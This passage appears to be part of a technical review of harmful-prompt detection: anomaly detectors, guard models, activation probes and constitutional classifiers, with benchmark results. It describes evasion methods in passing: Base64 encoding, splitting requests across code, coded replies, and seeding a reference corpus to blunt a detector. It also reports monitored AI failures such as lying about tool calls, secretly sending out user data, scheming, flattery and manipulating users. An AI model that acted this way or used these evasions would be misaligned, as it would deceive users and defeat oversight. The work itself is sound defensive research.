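The test samples must be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent prompts would. The test samples also can't be the messages used to set the threshold, since the operator chose the threshold to give few alarms on those messages.

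### Testing for source recognition

Before measuring recall, a tester should check whether the detector mainly recognises where text comes from. This requires harmless text from a second source, such as questions from a public forum if the reference corpus consists of instructions to chat assistants. The tester calculates two AUROCs, one for separating new text like the reference corpus from the second source and one for separating it from harmful text. If they are about equal, the detector may be reacting only to the change of source, and a high AUROC on harmful text is not evidence that it detects harm. The tester should then compare the harmful text directly with the second source, where an AUROC near 0.5 would confirm the problem.

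Safety datasets are easy to tell apart, so this problem is likely to be common. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of harmful and harmless inputs and trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to identify which dataset each input came from. It was right 96.6% of the time. Several of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to get the safety label right.

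Fomin then trained probes to detect harmful inputs. When the training and test inputs came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. In three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. On harmless text from sources left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts but 17.4% of Enron emails.

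Anomaly detectors have the same weakness as these trained probes. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a Mahalanobis detector on a model that accepts images and text. The detector was trained on only 414 harmless examples and had an AUROC of 0.994 on a standard jailbreak test, higher than several much more elaborate systems. But the harmless test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples. The study also found that detectors of this type tend to mistake harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources for malicious ones.

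Changing only the harmless text can change how well a detector appears to work. *TERM* (2026) measured how well the activations in each layer of several models separated the harmful requests in AdvBench from harmless text. Many layers did worse when the harmless text was ordinary instructions than when it was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With ordinary instructions, many layers in the Llama and Qwen models were close to chance. Separating harmful requests from mathematics problems is too easy to be a useful test.

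A classifier that only counts words is another useful control. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such a classifier was 84% to 100% accurate on common pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, and usually more than 95% accurate. If counting words works that well, a high score from a more sophisticated detector doesn't show that it has recognised anything beyond differences in vocabulary.

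### Matching harmful and harmless inputs

The main test should use harmful and harmless inputs from the same source, with similar length, style and subject. JailbreakBench partly does this by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic (*Unread or Unenforced?*, 2026). *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that its method separated harmful and harmless prompts less well when these harmless requests replaced routine ones. However, some of the harmless labels are debatable. For example, many operators would want to flag the request for an email that prompts a user for login credentials.

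Matching can also show what a detector responds to. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and the probes were at least 98.6% accurate on new examples of both. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the original sentence pattern, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had apparently learned to flag short "how to" requests because the harmful datasets were full of them.

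For detectors that score long documents or web pages, a tester can insert harmful text into some copies and harmless text of the same length into others. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes this kind of control for AI agents that read instructions from a computer screen. One control replaces the malicious text with gibberish of the same character length, and another replaces it with a real, harmless instruction of about the same length. A detector that flags all three versions may be responding only to the presence of added text.

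### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two widely used benchmarks contain harmless prompts that look harmful. The benchmarks were designed to measure how often chat models refuse such prompts, but people also use them to test detectors.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. The types include prompts with ambiguous words, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, as well as violent figures of speech, questions about killing in video games, and requests for the definition of a crime. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person.

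The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest are similar in length, style and vocabulary, so a detector can't do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. This makes XSTest a good test of whether a score reflects meaning. But a low false positive rate on the safe prompts alone proves little, because every prompt is a single short English question, and an anomaly detector might treat safe and unsafe ones alike as ordinary. XSTest is also too small to measure a very low false positive rate. Even if a detector flagged none of the 250 safe prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, and that limit would apply only to similar questions.

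*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger because language models wrote it. The model Mixtral wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that sound risky but should be safe. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 difficult ones that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

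OR-Bench has enough harmless prompts to show which subjects cause the most false alarms, but its labels aren't accurate enough to confirm a very low false positive rate. In a comparison with expert labels, the three models together passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. A perfect detector would flag these and appear to have a false positive rate of 1.8%, nearly 20 times the 0.1% needed in the example above. The actual share before the vote was below 10%, so the error should be smaller. But it could be larger among the 1,000 difficult prompts, since models may have refused some of them because they were harmful.

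A language model wrote OR-Bench's prompts, so perplexity detectors may also raise fewer false alarms on them than on prompts people wrote about the same subjects.

Both benchmarks also omit the harmless inputs that an anomaly detector is most likely to flag, such as messages in rare dialects, broken code, chemical names and long pasted documents. A detector could therefore score well on both and still flag nearly every message in Swahili.

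### Reporting errors by group and by kind of harm

A tester should report the false positive rate separately for each dialect, language and subject, because the overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If messages in one dialect make up 2% of harmless traffic and the detector flags 30% of them, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers harmless traffic as a whole. An operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each language, but each threshold needs its own calibration set, and confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless test messages per language. Separate thresholds for dialects would be harder to set, because software often can't identify a dialect reliably from a short message.

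Tests of recall should keep whole kinds of harm out of the detector's development. In Fomin's experiment, the probe classified 71.1% of direct harmful requests correctly when its training data left out only the dataset being tested. When the training data left out both datasets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy fell to 44.6%. The two datasets are similar, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks, the same change reduced accuracy by only one percentage point.

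An anomaly detector doesn't train on harmful examples, but its developers may still choose the embedding model, layer or number of neighbours based on results on familiar benchmarks. The final test should therefore use kinds of harm that played no part in those choices. Developers should also repeat the test with several random samples of the reference text, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing the reference examples could greatly alter which jailbreaks a detector caught, and that a change that helped it catch one kind could make it worse at catching others.

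## Comparing anomaly detectors with trained classifiers and word lists

An operator can look for signs of harm directly, using a list of forbidden words or a classifier trained on labelled examples, instead of measuring how unusual an input is. Anthropic and OpenAI use trained classifiers to block requests on the subjects they consider most dangerous. The effectiveness of word lists and classifiers depends largely on how they handle harms that nobody listed or labelled.

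### Word lists

A word-list filter flags a message if it contains enough of the listed words and phrases. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a more refined version in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored each document by how densely it mentioned names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so one alarming name in a long report counted for little. This method took the least compute of those they tried.

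A word list needs no training, and the operator can see why it flagged a message and quickly add a new slur. But it treats a listed word the same whatever the sentence means, which is why nearly 18% of the web pages that Luccioni and Viviano searched contained a term from their hate list. Lists are also easy to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attacker replaced the name of a toxin with "protein", which no sensible list would include.

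### Classifiers that count words

A statistical classifier learns from labelled examples how much each word should count. Many of these classifiers use *TF-IDF*, which gives a word w in a text the value

count of w in the text × log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of training texts and n_w is the number that contain w. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 prompts contain "the" and 20 contain "unfiltered". One "unfiltered" then has a value of 6.2 and one "the" only 0.1. *Logistic regression* multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm.

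This method ignores word order, so "a drug that stops a poison" and "a poison that stops a drug" get the same score. *fastText*, another fast classifier, learns an embedding for each word, and optionally for each pair of neighbouring words, then classifies the average of these embeddings. The pairs capture only a little of the word order. For example, the two phrases above share four of their five pairs.

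*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers on about 1,500 jailbreaks and 13,700 other prompts, nearly all from one collection. Logistic regression on TF-IDF word values caught 84.8% of the jailbreaks, a more flexible classifier using the same values caught 95.7%, and a fine-tuned BERT caught 98.3%. The reported accuracies imply that logistic regression wrongly flagged roughly 7% to 11% of the other prompts, the more flexible classifier about 3%, and BERT under 2%.

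Word counts did surprisingly well. When Hawkins and colleagues used BERT's features without fine-tuning it, logistic regression caught only 81.0%, fewer than with word counts. This is probably because jailbreaks of this period shared a vocabulary. Many mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or "DAN", an unrestricted character the model is told to play. A polite request for dangerous help contains none of these words, and the study did not test such requests separately.

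### Guard models

A guard model uses a language model to process the message, so it can take word order and context into account. An operator can give a general chat model a written policy and ask whether the message violates it. This needs no labelled examples, but it takes a lot of compute because a large model has to process every message. A developer can instead fine-tune a smaller model on labelled examples, which takes more work beforehand but less compute to run.

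A classifier's main advantage over an anomaly detector comes from its labels, which provide information about both terms of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule: how probable an input is among harmful messages and how probable it is among harmless ones. A classifier can therefore learn that a polite question about making a nerve agent is harmful even though its style is ordinary. It can also pass harmless messages in a rare language, as Feng and colleagues' guard model did with Swahili conversations.

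Sharma and colleagues developed a way to produce labelled examples in bulk. They wrote a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons, for example, forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies covering the list, and other programs translated and paraphrased them, and disguised them using known jailbreak techniques.

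The researchers trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the replies. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a reply midway. The permitted examples matter a great deal because they train the classifier to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. They offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

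An improved version, based on the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was much more practical. A chat model guarded by its classifiers blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the same model without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Three versions of a larger model, given instructions but not fine-tuned, did worse on all three measures.

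The 95% figure measures how well the classifiers handled new ways of disguising a harm they were trained to detect. Every attempt targeted one of ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution, so the test didn't measure whether the classifiers would recognise harms the constitution left out. The classifiers also raised more false alarms on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

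### Cheaper classifiers using probes

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long computer program, where the input classifier missed them. They also had the model reply in code, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", which the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for a way to screen traffic first using less compute.

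They used a probe on the chat model's own activations, which the model has to compute anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a hundred harmless tokens, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat those as suspicious too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at position t by

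w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The most suspicious part of an exchange then gets most of the weight. A harmless opening costs the probe almost nothing, while a confident false alarm anywhere costs it a lot.

The best probe let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeed, nearly matching a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

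In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the fine-tuned Haiku model, which helps make the final decision. The table compares this system with earlier versions. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Traffic refused |
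|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as Sharma and colleagues' version did, the new design would add less than 1%.

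The evidence that the newer design is also more robust is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier study's 0.38 percentage points, but they measured the 2025 design at 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

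A refusal rate of 0.05% is still very low. At that rate, an assistant that receives a million prompts a day would refuse 500 of them, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. On the same traffic, the perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tested would have flagged more than 60,000 harmless prompts a day.

### What developers use in late 2026

Anthropic now offers one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead, so a user whose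 harmless request is blocked by mistake still gets a reply, though of somewhat lower quality.

These classifiers cover far more than weapons, and they have caused more trouble for legitimate users. When Fable 5 was released in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though biology blocks fell by only about 40%. None of these figures is a false positive rate, because Anthropic surely meant to block some of those requests.

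Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that OpenAI has used, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology and, if it does, a classifier that needs more compute examines it. In September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring wherever outside users' copies of GPT-6 Astra use software tools, which it says takes significant compute. That monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than for harmful requests.

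Companies keep some details of their defences secret, so they may also run anomaly detectors that they have not disclosed. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe does not include one.

### Harms missing from the training data

Feng and colleagues' guard models did much worse on kinds of misbehaviour left out of their training, and commercial guard models may have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as a security audit. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, while Granite Guardian 3.2 fell less, from 56.2%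 to 49.7%.

Part of the drop comes from the different share of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A model that called everything safe would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points with no change in its ability to recognise harm. The falls of 26 and 28 points for LlamaGuard-3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B may therefore be very weak evidence that they are worse at recognising harm in the new prompts.

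Qwen3Guard's fall is too large to explain this way. It made about 117 mistakes on the published prompts, so it caught at least 85% of the roughly 800 harmful ones, even if every mistake was a harmful prompt it missed. It gave 49 correct answers on the new set, so it caught at most 36% of the 135 harmful prompts there.

It is less clear that novelty was the cause. Young wrote the new prompts to be hard to detect, so a guard model might have missed them even after training on similar ones. It is also debatable whether some of them are harmful. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which many operators would want an assistant to answer. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

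Hawkins and colleagues got much more encouraging results when they left whole types of jailbreak out of BERT's training data. The fine-tuned model still caught 96% of jailbreaks that asked the chat model to play a character, and all of those that told it to act as a superior model or enter an unrestricted mode. It did worst on appeals to ethics, which they consider the type least like the others, but still caught 92% of them.

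That test was probably too easy. Three of the five types belong to one family, so when one of them was left out, the training data still included two close relatives. Another classifier assigned most of the type labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some examples of the "unseen" type probably stayed in the training data. The two studies are compatible if classifiers are good at detecting variations on a known trick but poor at detecting requests that no longer look like a trick.

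Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, found both outcomes in a single system. Reflex-Guard converts a prompt into an embedding and passes it to a small classifier, which they trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. They tested it on three attacks that it had not trained on:

| Attack | Prompts | Caught at the normal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string added to a request | 60 | 100% |
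| Request encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 100 | 100% after decoding, 7% without |
| Request split up inside a harmless-looking template | 60 | 0% |

The result for encoded requests depended almost entirely on a simple program that finds Base64 text and decodes it before the classifier runs. An operator could put such a program in front of any detector. Without decoding, a perplexity filter would probably do better than this classifier, since language models assign encoded text very low probability, but it would also flag harmless encoded data that programmers paste in.

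The samples are small, so a detector that catches 60 out of 60 prompts could still have a true recall of about 95%. Prompts made by the same method also provide less evidence than independent ones would.

Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 template attacks without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. Their other figures contradict this. Most of these attacks reportedly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the new threshold. Even at the higher threshold, the reported precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) was 95.2%, which implies about 120 false alarms. The complete failure at the normal threshold is therefore more believable than the success at the lower one.

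Speed is the system's clearer strength. The fastest version took about 38 milliseconds per prompt, nearly all of it spent computing the embedding. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with 255 milliseconds for the guard model Llama Guard 2, but they took that figure from earlier work and did not run both on the same hardware.

### Sorting training documents

The most direct comparison between classifiers and a probability score comes from work on filtering training data. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to find information about weapons in the text used to train Anthropic's models, so that they could remove it. One was a likelihood ratio between a model specialised in harmful text and a general model.

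Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, scored highest when given a written policy, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94, and the likelihood ratio and fastText both scored lower. The likelihood ratio also cost far more to run than the small classifier because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. fastText cost orders of magnitude less than the small classifier. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 for the word list because they had designed it to find only some of the harms. Adding it to the small classifier brought no consistent improvement.

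The test documents were answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to harmless and dangerous science questions, and results on them did not reliably predict results on real web pages. When Chen and colleagues filtered training text with the small classifier followed by the large model, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, without a significant loss elsewhere.

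A good document filter may still be a poor prompt filter. A dangerous document contains the information itself, often in technical terms, whereas a prompt may ask for it in a few everyday words. A document filter doesn't need to respond within a fraction of a second, but it must use little enough compute to run on billions of pages. Its individual mistakes also matter less, because a model learns from many documents, while a single missed prompt can produce a dangerous answer. People who send prompts can also reword them until one gets past the filter, which people who wrote old web pages had no reason to do.

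*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 study, found that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that input filters can help only while users reach a model through the developer's own service. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the input filter, but can't easily restore knowledge that was filtered out of its training data.

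### The methods side by side

The table combines these results with those for perplexity and distance. The percentages come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of each method's strengths. "Untested" marks cells without direct evidence, and anything after it is a prediction.

| | Word lists | Statistical classifiers | Guard models and probes | Probability scores | Distance scores |
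|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data needed | None, but someone must write the list | Usually thousands of examples | Thousands of examples, which a model can write; none for a model that reads a policy | None | None, but needs safe prompts like the real traffic |
| Cost | Lowest | Very low | High for a large model; almost nothing for a probe | Low | Low |
| Nonsense strings | Untested; would miss the string itself | 60 of 60 caught using embeddings; untested with word counts | Untested separately | At least 99% caught in one test | Untested separately |
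| Fluent requests | Untested; easy to evade by rewording | 85% to 96% of familiar jailbreaks caught with word counts; polite requests untested | More than 95% of disguised requests blocked on one subject | Mostly missed | 17% to 88% missed when flagging 5% of safe prompts |
| New harms | Untested; would miss them until someone adds the words | Untested on new subjects; 0 of 60 caught in one new disguise | Often missed: recall of 39% in one test and at most 36% in another | Untested separately; depends on how unusual the wording is | Untested separately; depends on how unusual the embedding is |
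| False alarms | 18% of web pages contained a term from one hate list; untested on prompts | About 3% to 11% of harmless prompts | At most 0.05% of traffic in a system limited to weapons; higher for scientific questions | 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions in one test; more for dialect and code | 98% of harmless Swahili conversations in one test, before recalibration |

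## Running an anomaly detector beside a classifier

A guard model can miss a kind of harm absent from its training examples, and an anomaly detector can flag a harmless message just because it is in Swahili. An operator can run both on the same input to get separate scores for how harmful and how unfamiliar it looks. A new kind of attack may then get a high anomaly score even if the guard model rates it as safe.

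### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues combined the scores with a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_anomaly(x)

The weight λ sets how much the anomaly score counts. It also has to correct for a difference in scale, because typical Mahalanobis distances in the experiments were between 50 and 100, while the guard model's raw scores were far smaller. The table uses invented scores to show how the sum behaves when λ is 0.05 and the monitor flags anything above 5.

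| Conversation | Guard score | Mahalanobis distance | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | −4 | 60 | −1.0 | Passes, correctly |
| Familiar kind of harmful request | 4 | 65 | 7.3 | Flagged, correctly |
| New kind of jailbreak | 0 | 110 | 5.5 | Flagged, correctly |
| Ordinary-looking reply with insecure code | −4 | 75 | −0.3 | Passes: a missed harm |
| Harmless chat in Swahili | −4 | 200 | 6.0 | Flagged: a false alarm |

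The jailbreak gets through the guard model, but its distance pushes the sum over the threshold. The drawback, as the Swahili chat shows, is that distance has no upper limit, so a large enough one outweighs even a very confident "safe" from the guard model.

An operator can't choose λ by checking which value catches the most new attacks, because those attacks would then no longer be new. Feng and colleagues used only familiar harms to choose λ, the kinds that the guard model had trained on. They picked the largest λ that did not reduce recall on these harms when the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

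This rule protects recall on known harms but doesn't account for unfamiliar harmless text. It therefore gives the anomaly score as much weight as possible, even if that causes many false alarms on other languages or program code. An operator could add a second condition, such as flagging no more than 2% of a varied set of harmless foreign-language messages. This would still require no examples of new harms.

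### Testing on harms left out of training

Developers have trained existing guard models on so many kinds of harm that researchers would have to discover new kinds to test the models properly. Developers would probably then add these to the next models' training data. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset.

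The guard models' training set contained about 85,000 conversations. The prompts came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, a language model wrote replies with varying levels of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each conversation was. The test sets for the seven held-out kinds of failure contained 583 to 2,203 conversations each.

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The perplexity score comes from a copy of the model tuned on safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis score comes from the guard model's activations.

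| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Inventing tools or lying about failed software calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secretly using tools, for example to send out user data | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming against the user in written reasoning | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
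| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include an eighth set, the familiar harmful conversations, of which every version caught about 91%. For the seven held-out kinds alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Detection improved most for jailbreaks. Many of them hide a request in a cipher or surround it with irrelevant text, so even a detector that isn't trained to recognize harm can flag them as unusual. The combined monitor still missed nearly all the deceptive software calls and insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in a deceptive call are unusual, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them.

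The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At a rate of 2%, the guard model alone reached 44.1%, nearly matching the combined monitor's average at 1%. So an operator could get much of the benefit just by lowering the guard model's threshold. Because harmful prompts are rare, a large chat service needs much lower false positive rates, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

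### Small models, large models and labelled examples

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both anomaly scores matched the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone, with published averages of 36.7% and 36.0% respectively. If this held generally, adding anomaly scores would improve a monitor with little extra compute.

But the Gemma models did not show the same pattern. The 2-billion-parameter version with both scores averaged 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone. In the 27-billion-parameter version, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model poorly, since they used the same settings for every size. The rule for choosing λ could also explain the small gain, because a very small λ would leave the guard model's results almost unchanged.

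The Mahalanobis detector also benefited indirectly from labelled examples of harm. With the guard model's activations, it raised the published average from 38.8% to 44.8%. With activations from the original Gemma model, which had not trained on the labelled conversations, the best result was 40.0%, so a detector whose features came only from ordinary text would have added very little here. Training to separate safe from unsafe conversations seems to have given the guard model features that also helped distinguish new harms.

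Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied labelled examples would help. For each kind of failure, they trained a guard model on the original data plus examples of the other six kinds. Recall on the omitted kind averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding anomaly scores. The comparison favours labels somewhat, because the two kinds of software deception are similar and training on one helped with the other. Recall on scheming rose to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%.

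For jailbreaks, the anomaly scores had higher recall (70.0%) than the guard model trained on the other six kinds (61.2%). An operator with the resources should therefore both collect more kinds of labelled harm and run an anomaly detector. MOOD does not show how much the detector would add to a guard model already trained on the more varied data.

MOOD provides only limited evidence about harmful inputs. Six of the seven sets contain bad behaviour by the assistant, often in reply to a harmless request. Even for jailbreaks, the monitors scored the whole conversation, including the assistant's reply, which would not be available to a filter that checks only prompts.

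The restriction also covers only the data used for fine-tuning. Gemma and Qwen's original training data probably included insecure code, flattery and descriptions of jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as misbehaviour mostly from later training, so the test still resembles a real encounter with a new harm. Their argument seems reasonable for the guard models' labels, but MOOD can't measure how filtering the original training text would affect either score.

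### False alarms in Swahili

The table compares false alarms in Feng and colleagues' Swahili test, which used 500 harmless machine-translated conversations, with the published average recall.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
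| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |
| With a language model's rating of its own uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall by six points but made the monitor almost useless for people writing in Swahili. Adding perplexity instead gave most of that gain with far fewer false alarms. Having a language model rate its confidence that a conversation was acceptable gave a smaller gain but hardly any false alarms.

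It may seem surprising that 20 examples could change a detector fitted to tens of thousands of conversations. One likely explanation is that covariance is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose that Swahili shifts a conversation's activations in one direction, a distance d from the centre. If the operator adds m such conversations to n ordinary ones, and m is much smaller than n, the new distance in that direction is roughly

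d_new = d / √(1 + (m/n) × d²)

As an invented example, if d is 200, n is 40,000 and m is 20, the distance falls from 200 to about 44, because the added examples make the detector treat large movements in that direction as normal variation. If the conversation's other features contribute a distance of 60, the conversation's total distance falls from about 209 to 74, which is within the usual range of 50 to 100.

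### Keeping the reference corpus up to date

An operator can fix some false alarms quickly by adding reviewed examples to the reference corpus. This should be a regular task, because users keep bringing new languages, file formats and slang. These additions will gradually make the corpus less like any curated text it started with. A detector based on an encyclopedia, for example, would need so many added prompts that it would eventually compare inputs mostly with ordinary traffic.

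However, the same change can make harmful text look normal, because the formula above applies to any conversation that Swahili moves in that direction, including a request for help with a poison. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't show that the monitor could still catch them. The guard model's lack of false alarms also doesn't show that it understood Swahili, since a guard model that classified all Swahili as safe would raise no false alarms either.

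An attacker could exploit these updates by sending hundreds of harmless Base64-encoded messages, waiting for the operator to add some to the reference corpus, and then sending harmful requests in the same encoding. By then, the anomaly detector would no longer flag Base64 as unusual. The classifier might also miss these requests, since Ahmed and colleagues' classifier, when used without a decoder, caught only 7% of encoded requests.

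Before adding a new kind of text to the curated set, an operator should limit how many examples come from any one account and have someone confirm that they are harmless. The operator should also collect or write harmful messages of the same kind and measure recall on them before and after the change. If the anomaly detector stops catching these messages, the update must not go live until the guard model can catch them.

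The effect of adding an example also depends on the type of detector. With a nearest-neighbour detector, a new example makes only nearby inputs look normal, so one harmless Swahili recipe would do little to hide a Swahili question about poisons. But the operator would need many more examples to stop the false alarms.

### Filters in stages

Instead of adding the scores for every input, an operator can run a cheap check on all traffic and use an expensive one only where necessary. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their cheap check was a probe on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their expensive one was a language model with written instructions. If p is the probe's score, the rule is

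- pass the prompt if p ≤ τ₁
- ask the language model if τ₁ < p < τ₂
- flag the prompt if p ≥ τ₂

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. One combination still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

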